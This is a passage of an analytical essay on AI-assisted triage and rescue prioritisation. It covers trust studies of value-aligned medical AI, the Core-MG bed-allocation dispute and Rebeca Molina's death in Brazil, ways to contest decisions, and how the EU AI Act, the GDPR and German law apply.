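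McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants saw decisions by a machine tuned to resemble them, one tuned to differ from them, and an untuned baseline, and rated their trust in each. They tended to trust a machine more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 for machines tuned on one attribute and 0.23 for those tuned on several.

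These correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA aimed for a correlation of 0.5 in the second phase but planned to use a different statistic, so the figures are not directly comparable.

When participants had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, matching DARPA's target for the second phase, up from 60% in the first. People can choose one machine this consistently even when the correlation is weak, because they may prefer it only slightly while differing greatly in how much they trust machines in general.

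But the 85% figure does not show that medics would give up control, because respondents who wanted neither machine still had to pick one. It also does not show that patients would do better. In a virtual-reality test, the attribute scores predicted whom participants treated and evacuated first, which suggests that the scores capture real tendencies, though the test was only a simulation.

Smith and colleagues tested a related question for the same programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When a machine's triage decision agreed with the participant's, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations helped most when the two already agreed. This suggests that a biased medic will trust a machine that shares the bias, and that its explanations will make the medic more confident.

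British researchers have also tried the method. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials that the UK's defence research laboratory ran in October 2025. Participants reviewed a supposed medic's decisions, said whether they would delegate to that person, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Hiding this kept general feelings about AI from influencing their answers. But it also gave them no chance to consider whether a machine should have this authority at all, which is the harder question. Dstl's announcement in March 2026 gave no results.

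The second American phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) says that its approach supports human judgement instead of overriding it. That may describe the design fairly, but the company also describes the second phase as a step towards delegation without human supervision. A medic who tunes such a machine beforehand influences its decisions but cannot correct them during the rescue.

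### Shared values and legitimacy

A machine that shares the operator's values may suit the operator, but the casualties did not agree to those values. If a medic favours their own unit, a machine perfectly aligned with that medic will do so too, and the programme will score this as a success.

The Geneva rule excludes two of the four attributes as grounds for priority, since neither belonging to the medic's unit nor being blameless is an urgent medical reason. The conflict is most serious for merit focus, because the person a medic is most likely to blame may be a wounded enemy, who has the same claim to care under the Convention as the soldiers he shot.

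Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) demonstrate such a setting in *ALIGN*, using a scene in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without tuning, a small language model chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers set it to high "moral desert", it chose the other person because that person had more "moral merit". The scene is civilian, so the Convention does not apply, but the same setting on a battlefield would put blame ahead of medical need.

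Affiliation focus is easier to defend when two patients have equally urgent injuries, as in Dstl's scenario, because medical need can't determine who goes first. A medic might say that choosing a comrade doesn't override the other patient's medical claim. But if medics settled every such tie this way, soldiers from other units would always come second. Treating whoever is nearer, or tossing a coin, would settle each tie without making unit membership a reason for priority.

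In unavoidable accidents, the German commission's ninth rule also bans distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Applied literally to rescue, the rule would ban triage, since every triage method depends on people's physical condition. But the cases differ because a car may injure someone who was safe, while a rescuer chooses among people already in danger.

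The commission recognised that difference. It thought saving as many people as possible might be reasonable when several lives are already in danger, but its members could not agree and it called for further study. Germany has since legislated separately on hospital triage. The ninth rule is therefore a good argument against treating age or sex as a measure of someone's worth, but it gives little guidance on weighing B's urgency against C's.

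The rule also says that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This gives some weight to who caused the danger, so defenders of merit focus could find some support in it. But the clause limits whom a car may harm to protect its passengers, and does not allow a rescuer to leave a guilty casualty in the water.

The programme's defenders can fairly reply that measuring a preference does not mean endorsing it. Medics may favour their own units whether or not anyone measures it, and a score could reveal a hidden bias so that an army could retrain the medic. DARPA also hired legal and ethics advisers from the beginning. Its description of decisions with no right answer fits "search or stay" well, because experienced medics can reasonably disagree about when to leave a patient and look for others, and a commander may have good reasons to change the balance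 during a mission.

The description does not fit merit and affiliation well. Experts may disagree about them too, but the Convention has already settled whether they may affect the order of treatment in war.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a paper on building AI for people with different values, points out that someone must decide which attributes users may adjust, and that some may need to be off limits. By contrast, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), Kitware's paper on its method, measures success by whether a model can follow arbitrary trade-offs between values. That goal is reasonable for a laboratory test but too permissive for a rescue robot.

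Making models easier to steer could also make it easier to make them unfair. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a triage test in which "fairness" means considering only the severity of injuries, and models have to follow low settings as well as high ones. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched 88% of the high targets and 22% of the low ones across six attributes. The paper's method raised the figure for low targets to 68% and barely changed the figure for high ones. Some low settings are harmless, such as low risk aversion, but a model that follows all of them will also follow an instruction to be less fair.

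A rescue authority could fix merit and affiliation at zero and leave "search or stay" adjustable within limits. Some medics would then trust the machine slightly less, since its settings would no longer match all their preferences. Alignment predicted trust only weakly, so this small loss is worth accepting to keep preferences about merit and affiliation from affecting the order of treatment.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that it can be right to delegate a specific task to a machine with quite different values if the machine is more accurate or has better options. Suppose an operator wants the most expected survivors but cannot tell the three flood victims apart. Choosing an order at random gives 1.45 expected survivors, while a machine that follows "sickest first" gives 1.50, so the operator does slightly better by delegating even though the machine has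 a different aim.

Even if a machine produces good results for the operator, it needs a rule that its rescue authority had the right to adopt and can defend to the people it ranks. This requirement also creates an exception to the case against overrides based on values. If a military robot is set to favour its own unit, an operator who puts an outsider in more urgent need first is departing from the machine's rule to follow the law, and the authority should always allow that. The operator can't make that correction once the link to the robot fails, so someone has to check the settings before the robot leaves.

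## How can the people who were ranked contest the decision?

C has the strongest reason to object to the order B, C, A but is the least able to. Someone in the water may be unconscious, and even a person who is awake cannot know that a list exists. If the rescue goes badly, C will die before anyone can hear an appeal.

A successful challenge on C's behalf moves C up the list and B down. B doesn't know about the list either and isn't there to answer the challenge. A fair procedure therefore has to consider the harm to B as well as listen to whoever speaks for C.

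### Who can speak for a casualty

How much a challenge can achieve depends mostly on how much time is left:

| Route | Time available | What it can change | Who can act for the casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact during the rescue | Seconds or minutes | An estimate, and through it the order | A companion, a caller, a medic at the scene |
| Rapid appeal | Up to a few hours | A wrong application of the rule | The treating doctor, a relative, an advocate on duty |
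| Later review | Weeks to years | The rule itself, and redress for the family | The family, a patient group, a prosecutor |

In the flood, only a factual correction is fast enough. A friend on the bank who phones the operator to say that C is in a terrible state won't help C, because the software already gives C the lowest chance of survival of the three. Under "most expected survivors", and with the other figures unchanged, C should go first only if waiting from 10 to 20 minutes would lower C's chance by more than 0.30, the amount B's chance falls over the same wait. It would be more useful to report that C is stronger than the software estimated but is holding a branch that is about to break. If the software then put C's chance at 0.60 at 10 minutes and 0.20 at 20, the order C, B, A would give 1.80 expected survivors, against 1.70 for B, C, A. An operator who takes such calls should therefore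 ask what is changing as well as how bad things are.

This route favours people who have company. C's friend can phone, but B may be alone across the river. An authority can reduce the imbalance by having someone check the casualties nobody has called about and, when there is time, by acting only on facts that a camera or medic can confirm.

In a hospital, the treating doctor is the obvious person to appeal on behalf of an unconscious patient, because the doctor knows the case and a relative may be hours away. But a doctor who also decided the ranking would be both making the appeal and judging it.

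### Appeals in the ventilator plans

American plans for rationing ventilators dealt with this problem by separating the two roles. In 2015 the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, which advises the state on bioethics, published its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines*. Under them, the treating doctor supplies the clinical data, and a triage officer or committee that does not treat the patient makes the decision, so the doctor remains free to argue for the patient. Staff also reassess each patient on a ventilator after 48 and 120 hours, so a change in condition leads to a new decision without anyone requesting it.

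The task force considered letting families or doctors appeal individual decisions before hospitals carried them out, or having a committee review past decisions periodically. It recommended doing both, but limiting immediate appeals to procedural or technical mistakes, such as ignoring one of the clinical criteria. Broader complaints would go to the periodic review, which could lead to changes for later patients.

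The University of Pittsburgh's 2020 model policy, whose scoring New Jersey adopted, made a similar distinction. An appeal for a patient still waiting for a ventilator could claim only that the triage team had miscalculated the priority score or misapplied a tiebreaker. The team would then recalculate the score. If the team proposed to take a ventilator away from someone already using it, an independent committee would hear a wider range of arguments, because such decisions require more clinical judgement. Neither kind of appeal could challenge the framework itself.

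This limit is reasonable because another patient is waiting for the same ventilator and may die during a long hearing. A team can check a calculation in minutes, but it cannot settle that quickly whether the young should come before the old. An objection to the rule also concerns everyone the rule ranks. If a hospital accepted it for only one patient, that patient would be ranked on different terms from the rest, and the most persistent families would gain the most.

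An appeal that only rechecks the calculation cannot correct a mistake in the rule itself, such as the organ-failure score's treatment of creatinine. If a Black patient whom the score ranked too low had appealed, the team would have recalculated it from the same creatinine value and reached the same result. A later review could have corrected the scoring table, but that would have helped only other patients.

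Disability-rights groups avoided this problem by challenging plans before hospitals had to use them. In April 2020, after a complaint, Pennsylvania removed criteria that automatically gave people with particular disabilities a lower priority, and the federal health department's civil rights office closed its review. The change came early enough to protect people in a future shortage, though such a process is far too slow for a patient who already cannot breathe.

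Software also weakens part of the case for postponing objections to a rule. A computer can re-rank every patient within seconds, so a hospital that accepts the criticism of creatinine could stop using it for everyone at once, without favouring the person who complained. Somebody would still have to judge the criticism quickly. A duty official could reasonably do this when published evidence supports a claim of measurement error, but not when the dispute is about values, which the families of B and C are unlikely to settle in an hour.

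These procedures are largely untested in practice. New York never formally activated its guidelines during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how many families would have appealed or how long the hearings would have taken.

### Rebeca Molina and the Core-MG bed system

A death in Brazil in June 2026 shows what can happen when a family does learn of a score and tries to change it. In Minas Gerais state, doctors in 13 regional centres used software called SUSFácil to find beds for public patients who needed a transfer. In October 2025, *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, from the state government's news service, Agência Minas, described plans for a successor that would use AI to match data and find beds faster. The following March, the health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, said that AI would help staff sort cases and "does not replace the doctor",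 according to the agency's *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*. On 19 May the state switched to a new system, Core-MG, and moved the work to a single centre in Belo Horizonte, the state capital.

Two weeks later Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, entered hospital in the small municipality of São João Nepomuceno with suspected gallstones, according to Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, which draws on the Brazilian news outlet MG1. Her condition worsened quickly, and her family went to court to speed up a transfer to intensive care. After five days she reached a hospital about 300 kilometres away, where she died within hours. The listed cause is septic shock, though the family said doctors were still investigating whether something else, such as botulism, had contributed.

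Molina's twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, told MG1 that Molina should have scored 10 for severity but that "the system only accepted her as a 6.8". In *Woman’s Death Blamed on Hospital’s AI System*, Wilkins also quotes Furtado as saying that patients with a 6.9 or an 8 would go ahead of Molina, and that the system would not raise her score even as new test results came in.

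The state health department replied that the hospital had registered Molina immediately, that transfers depend on finding a free bed suited to the patient's clinical needs, and that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria. *Brazil*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that the department denied the system had harmed Molina and said doctors still supervised the process.

| Point | What supports it |
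|---|---|
| Molina waited about five days for intensive care and died hours after arriving | MG1's report, which the state's published replies do not dispute |
| Her score was 6.8 | The family's account |
| Doctors could not raise the score | The family's account; the state says that doctors reassess every request |
| AI produced the score | Press reports; the state has described AI plans but not how this score arose |
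| A faster transfer would have saved her | The family's belief; no published finding |

Despite the headlines, it is unclear what role AI played. In June the state published two descriptions of the working system, Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* and *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*. Hospital staff fill in mandatory fields, the software turns them into priority indicators and makes a first classification, and doctors at the centre then reassess each request. Neither description mentions AI, so the 6.8 could have come from a learned model or from a fixed formula like the organ-failure score. Molina would have waited just as long either way, but the difference affects how her family could contest the score. An expert with the formula and her form could recalculate it by hand and find out which entry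 kept it down, while a learned model would have to be available for testing.

The family's account and the state's may also be partly compatible. "Core" is the name of both a centre staffed by doctors and its software. Furtado said that "it's the Core", not the doctor at the bedside, that now decides who is seriously ill. That could describe software that ignored new results, or a doctor in Belo Horizonte who read the form and disagreed with a colleague 300 kilometres from any free bed. A log of each change to the score, and who reviewed it, would settle the question.

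### The wider dispute over Core-MG

Besides Molina's family, the city of Juiz de Fora also complained. On 9 June the city, whose hospitals serve the surrounding region, sued the state. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports the city's claims that the state had transferred data badly from the old system, that patients were going to more distant cities, and that more than 700 people had arrived outside the normal channel. The city asked the court to order immediate steps to restore normal transfers and an investigation of the effects. The suit challenged the whole system rather than appealing for any one patient. The state's lawyers declined to comment. *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação* (Zanella, 2026) reports both the suit and the death of another patient, a mother of twins, during a search for a neurological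 intensive care bed.

The state answered its critics by citing averages. According to Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública*, the average time in the queue fell from 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes in the first month, while daily requests rose from about 2,500 to about 4,500. The rise in requests makes the shorter average hard to interpret. If the original 2,500 patients had waited as long as before and the centre had placed the extra 2,000 instantly, the average would still have fallen to about 1 hour 32 minutes. This is an extreme assumption, and the service may have become faster, but the average alone cannot show that the sickest patients waited less. Molina waited five days, 80 times the new average.

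The state also announced that deaths had fallen 36% from the same period a year earlier, but did not say which deaths it had counted. At a hearing in the state legislature on 1 July, prosecutors complained that they could not see some indicators, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a bed. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) also reports their concerns about registering patients without identity papers and about wrong information on which hospitals could provide which treatments. Airton Carlos da Silva, a doctor who allocates beds in the capital, said that doctors in that role had not helped develop the system and had received too little training. The deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, replied that hospitals could register people without papers and promised to look into the reports.

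Some of the problems seem to have eased. In August the regional newspaper Folha da Manhã asked four municipalities about Core-MG. They reported better communication with the centre but said some seriously ill patients faced long waits.

No ruling on Molina's death or on the city's suit appears to have been published as of early December 2026. IBTimes UK reports that the family is suing over the death, but Gizmodo and Wilkins mention only the earlier action to get a transfer.

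### Which route could have helped in time

Molina had about 120 hours, far more than C has. Correcting the estimate would have been the fastest remedy, if her doctors could have entered each new test result and seen the score change. According to the family, the results were entered and the score did not rise.

A rapid appeal was the most promising alternative. Even if each appeal took two hours, there would have been time for a new one after every important change in Molina's condition. Whoever heard the appeal would have needed her test results, some information about the patients ahead of her and the authority to change the order. A doctor who saw only her file might have raised her score to 10 without realising that a patient with an 8 was equally close to death. None of the accounts mentions such a procedure, and the family went to court.

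Courts are a poor substitute because a judge's order to transfer a patient does not make a bed available. In 2022, for example, when the state still used SUSFácil, a woman with acute leukaemia was in an urgent care unit in Juiz de Fora that could not treat her. According to *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026), a judge ordered the state and the city on 30 October to find her a hospital place within 24 hours. She died in the unit a week later. The authorities blamed a shortage of beds and specialists, but *Mulher com leucemia morre esperando vaga em hospital* (Novais, 2026) reports that the appeal court still held them responsible. That decision, which also awarded damages to her four children, came almost four years after her death.

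Molina's sister was a lawyer, but the transfer still came late. Even a successful order may only shift the harm, because a sicker patient without a lawyer may lose the last suitable bed to the patient whose family sued. Minas Gerais spent R$692 million on health litigation in 2025, about 6% of all state health spending, according to Estado de Minas' *Transição em Minas* (2026).

The hearing and the city's suit came too late, or were too general, to get Molina a bed, but they could protect later patients if the critics obtain the data. The state could publish monthly deaths among waiting patients, grouped by score and length of wait. If patients with scores between 6 and 7 died as often as those with scores between 8 and 9 after similar waits, that would be strong evidence that the score underrated some patients in the lower group. National rules did not fill this gap. In February, Brazil's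 medical council had required human supervision of medical AI, but *Boletim CIIA Saude 16MAR26* (2026), from the Brazilian health AI research centre CI-IA Saúde, noted that the resolution lacked audit mechanisms.

### Designing a system that people can challenge

Some researchers argue that developers should build in ways to contest decisions before anyone uses the system. The legal scholar Marco Almada calls this "contestability by design" in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). A right to ask for a human reviewer achieves little if the system gives that reviewer no way to find the error or change the result.

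In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues reviewed earlier work and turned the idea into a framework with five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or third parties scrutinise the system. For Core-MG, interactive control would let a bedside doctor correct an entry and see the new score. A request for review would go to a second doctor with a deadline, then automatically to someone more senior if nobody answered in time. Scrutiny tools would give prosecutors the death figures they asked for.

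An explanation would not have been enough for Molina's family. Ploug and Holm, in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), argue that patients should be able to challenge a system's use of their data, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the AI and health professionals. Furtado's main complaint is about the division of work. Even if she knew exactly how the software reached 6.8, she would still not know why the doctor treating her sister could not overrule it.

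*Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante et al., 2024) proposes systems that can give reasons, consider a person's counter-arguments and revise a decision when those arguments succeed, all in the same exchange. A long exchange would be useless in a flood, but a short one is feasible. The friend reports the breaking branch, the software recalculates, and the operator sees whether the rescue order changes.

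There is little evidence that appeals satisfy the people who use them. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several designs in a large online experiment on social media moderation, *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None made participants see the decisions as fairer or more accountable than they did with no appeal. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision but also questioned the purpose of moderation and the use of automation. The stakes in triage are much higher, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that families will object to the rule even when the appeal form covers only errors. An authority that limits immediate appeals to errors should therefore forward other objections to the later review itself, rather than reject them and make grieving families start again.

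Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than software. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants in a large European city for *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), and one problem they identified was the city's limited capacity to develop and run AI responsibly. A review button in Core-MG would be of little use at night if no doctor was on duty to respond.

### An answer for C's family

C's family asks why the robot did not go to C first. The rescue authority can answer that going to C first would have raised C's chance of survival from 0.20 to 0.30 but cut B's from 0.70 to 0.40.

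The family may also want to know whether C would have lived if the robot had gone there first. In 100 floods like this one, C dies in 80 if the robot reaches C second and in 70 if it reaches C first. If earlier help never does harm, going to C first would have prevented 10 of those 80 deaths. So C would probably have died anyway, but there was about a one in eight chance that going there first would have saved C.

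The family can contest these figures. An independent expert can use the decision log to check what the robot measured and whether anyone reported a change in C's condition. If the evidence available at the time showed that C would lose more than 0.30 if the wait increased from 10 to 20 minutes, the robot broke its rule, and the family is entitled to an admission of error. If the check confirms the figures, the family can still argue for "sickest first" when the authority next reviews its rule, and B's family can argue against it.

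## What does the law require?

C's family can check the robot's figures only if somebody recorded them and has to hand them over. Whether the law requires this depends on the country, on what kind of product the robot is and, in the European Union, on when its developer first sold it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but its main duties start only in December 2027, and some systems sold before then may never have to meet them.

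### Where a rescue robot fits in the AI Act

The Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

Point 5(d) of the list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or prioritises the dispatch of police, firefighters and medical aid, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Read literally, the quoted words refer to dispatching triage systems, which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat that reading, but their examples include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department. They also count search, rescue and evacuation organisations as possible emergency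 services. The flood robot would therefore very probably be high-risk, since it decides where a rescue service goes first. The guidelines are only a draft, and courts may disagree with them.

A system can be on the high-risk list even if a person makes the decision. One of the Commission's examples is software that alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue but leaves the call-taker to decide what to do. The cardiac-arrest alert in Copenhagen would also be high-risk.

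The law exempts systems that only do preparatory work. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, applies this exemption to a commander's display that combines casualties' locations and body temperatures from responders, rescue robots and drones. The display organises facts without evaluating them for triage. RoboScout's map would not qualify because it marked who was urgent. A developer could make such a map qualify by removing the colours and showing only each person's pulse, but the medic would then have to interpret dozens of numbers under pressure.

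The Act also covers only AI. A program that applies START's thresholds exactly as people wrote them would probably fall outside it, although its mistakes could be just as deadly.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, it moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and into machinery law. The likely position of different systems is now as follows:

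| System | Rules that probably apply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks casualties or sends robots to them | AI Act, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage software that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment | AI Act, as a product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that keeps a ground robot from hitting people | Machinery law, with new AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Map of locations and temperatures, without any evaluation | AI Act's list, but exempt from the main duties | 2 December 2027 |
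| Robot that an army uses only for military purposes | Outside the AI Act | None |

One robot can appear in more than one row. Its steering may fall under machinery law while its ranking software remains a listed use, because the Omnibus removed machinery from the product route but did not change the list.

The route affects patients as well as developers. The Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights and its right to an explanation apply only to listed uses. The Commission's draft leaves unclear whether a triage tool that qualifies as a medical device also stays on the list. If it comes off the list, a hospital would owe patients less explanation for a tool that diagnoses them than for one that only sorts them. The Omnibus provides for systems that fall under both routes, which supports keeping the extra duties for these tools.

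Under the Act's recitals, the military exception does not cover a military robot used for a civilian or humanitarian purpose, such as the flood relief that armies often provide. The Act does not apply on the battlefield, but the Geneva rule on treatment priority does.

### The postponement and the systems sold before it ends

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. That is a fair reason to postpone tests that depend on those standards, but not to postpone logging, which a fire service can do without them.

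The treatment of systems already on the market is a more lasting concern. The high-risk rules apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The European Parliament and Council also made clear that if one unit is sold before that date, all later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose a developer sells its first triage robot on 1 December 2027, one day before the rules start. It could keep selling identical robots to private hospitals for years without meeting the high-risk duties. If it designed the robot for public authorities, both the developer and the authorities would have until 2 August 2030, 32 months later, to comply. A developer with a nearly finished robot therefore has a good reason to start selling it before the rules start.

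The developer may also have a reason not to improve the robot. If an audit found that it missed critical casualties more often when they had darker skin, retraining the model might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once. A small correction probably would not, but the Omnibus does not specify which changes count as significant. Other safety laws may still require the developer to fix a dangerous fault.

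To check whether a system works equally well for different ethnic groups, an auditor needs data that European law normally protects strictly. The Omnibus now lets developers and rescue authorities use such data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The Omnibus does not require rescue authorities to do this check.

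### Can the duties be met in seconds?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply before or after the rescue, so the need to decide quickly does not prevent compliance with them. The Act divides the duties between the developer (the "provider") and the rescue authority (the "deployer").

Logging is the easiest requirement to reconcile with speed, because a computer can record a ranking far faster than a robot can act on it. Articles 12, 19 and 26 require high-risk systems to record events automatically and both parties to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The required events are those that help to identify risks and monitor the system. The Act does not expressly require a record of what the operator saw or why the operator changed the order. Six months is also short compared with the time a grieving family may need to pursue a case. In the Brazilian leukaemia case, the appeal court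 ruled almost four years after the patient's death.

Article 13 requires the developer to give the rescue authority instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The authority can study these before it deploys the robot. The article does not require either party to tell residents how many false alarms the system counts as equal to one missed casualty.

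Human oversight is the hardest duty to meet during a fast rescue. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the rescue authority to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

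These articles do not require a person to approve every trip. A veto window, a review of flagged cases, or limits set in advance for a robot that loses its link could satisfy them. It is less clear whether oversight is "effective" when one operator has 44 seconds per casualty. A regulator could reasonably ask for the kind of evidence Green wants, such as results from testing operators with planted errors. A robot carrying B through floodwater would have to reach the bank before it could stop safely.

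Article 14 rules out a list that nobody can change, but it does not specify acceptable reasons for an operator to change one. A rescue authority could therefore build a robot that accepts any override and still discipline an operator who overrides it to help a cousin.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess a listed system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to cover:

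- how, how often and for how long the authority will use the system
- which groups it could affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee it
- what the authority will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

In similar cases an authority may rely on an earlier assessment, which would help a fire service that borrows a neighbouring service's robot during a flood.

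If there is an imminent threat to life, Article 46 of the Act also lets civil protection authorities use a high-risk system that has not passed its conformity assessment, provided they ask for authorisation during the use or soon afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard all its outputs. Discarding outputs is a sensible remedy for an unauthorised face match, but it cannot undo a rescue, and deleting the ranking could destroy the evidence that C's family needs.

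Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after a decision significantly harms them. They can ask the authority what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Omnibus did not formally postpone this article, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and shields systems already on the market, so hardly anyone can rely on the article yet.

Even after December 2027, C's family may have trouble using this right. It belongs to the person affected by the decision, and the Act does not mention relatives. If C dies, the family may need to rely on national law to get an answer. The Omnibus confirms that bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market regulator, but this does not give the family a personal remedy.

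### Rights against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A robot that leaves C in the water for another ten minutes makes such a decision if it uses C's personal data and no person is involved.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. But a decision that uses health data needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent, which C cannot give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Another part of the GDPR permits the use of health data to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, so the robot may measure C's pulse. That permission is not a ground for a fully automated decision under Article 22.

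A rescue authority therefore seems to need a specific law before it can let a robot rank casualties by their condition without human involvement. This is a problem when a radio link fails during a rescue, because the robot loses contact with its human supervisors. Legislators could solve this with a short provision that allows the robot to continue under a published rule and requires a review afterwards.

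An authority may not avoid Article 22 by having an operator click "accept". In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculated credit scores for banks. A bank made the final decision on each loan, but a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a priority order that operators almost always follow could count as an automated decision. The court set no percentage, so an authority can't be sure how often its operators have to depart from the list. Records showing that operators examined the evidence would be a better way to prove independence than frequent overrides, many of which could make the results worse.

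A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what a company must tell someone about an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

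In the flood, a good explanation under this ruling would be that C would have gone first if extending the wait from 10 to 20 minutes had lowered C's chance by more than 0.30. But the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, so C would have to survive to claim this explanation, unless national law gives the family a similar right.

The UK has loosened its version of the GDPR's Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. But the law keeps restrictions much like the GDPR's for decisions that use health data.

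In the flood, "first found, first served" needs only the order in which the robot found people, so a British service could probably automate it under the looser rules. "Most expected survivors" needs health data, so it falls under the stricter ones. The law would therefore make it easier to automate the rule that is expected to save fewer people (1.40 survivors rather than 1.70). Parliament presumably did not have such a case in mind, and it could pass a law to authorise "most expected survivors".

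### Germany's attempt to write a triage rule into law

Unlike most countries, Germany put the criteria themselves into a statute. It did so because people with severe disabilities feared that doctors would rank them last if intensive care beds ran out during the pandemic.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) sets out its December ruling that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to protect the disabled people who brought the case. Doctors' professional guidelines already prohibited ranking patients by disability, but they treated frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor outlook. The court thought that doctors could confuse these with disability or assume too readily that a disabled patient would not recover. A software developer faces the same problem, because deleting the "disability" field leaves information about disability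 in other fields.

The court said the law had to ensure that doctors considered only a patient's short-term chance of surviving the acute illness. Human dignity prohibits weighing one life against another, but parliament could set criteria for sharing out scarce treatment. The court also said that final responsibility for the medical evaluation rests with the treating doctors, which would be a serious obstacle to software that decided alone.

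Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises its main rules:

- Doctors had to decide by the patient's current, short-term chance of survival.
- They could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria.
- Two doctors with intensive care experience had to examine the patients independently and agree.
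- They could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.
- They had to document the procedure.

The ban on taking treatment away differs from New York's ventilator guidelines, under which staff reassess patients already receiving treatment. The short time horizon would have excluded a score based on five-year survival, like the one used to allocate donor livers in Britain.

Section 5c covered only intensive care shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease, so it never applied to floods. It would also be a poor model for flood rescue. If the robot went first to the person with the best short-term chance of survival, it would choose A, at 0.90, and the order A, B, C gives only 1.40 expected survivors. The criterion works better when every patient will die without the bed, but in this case A can wait for rescue.

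The two-doctor rule would also lower the expected number of survivors, from 1.70 to about 1.48 if the robot stood still for five minutes while the doctors agreed. That is slightly worse than sending the robot off at once under "sickest first". Doctors could instead agree on the rule and its limits before the flood, which would keep the second opinion without the delay.

Doctors challenged section 5c, and the court declared it void in an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November. According to the Library of Congress, the statute restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and the federal parliament had no power to pass it because the subject belongs to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, stresses that the court did not find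 the ban on withdrawing treatment wrong in substance.

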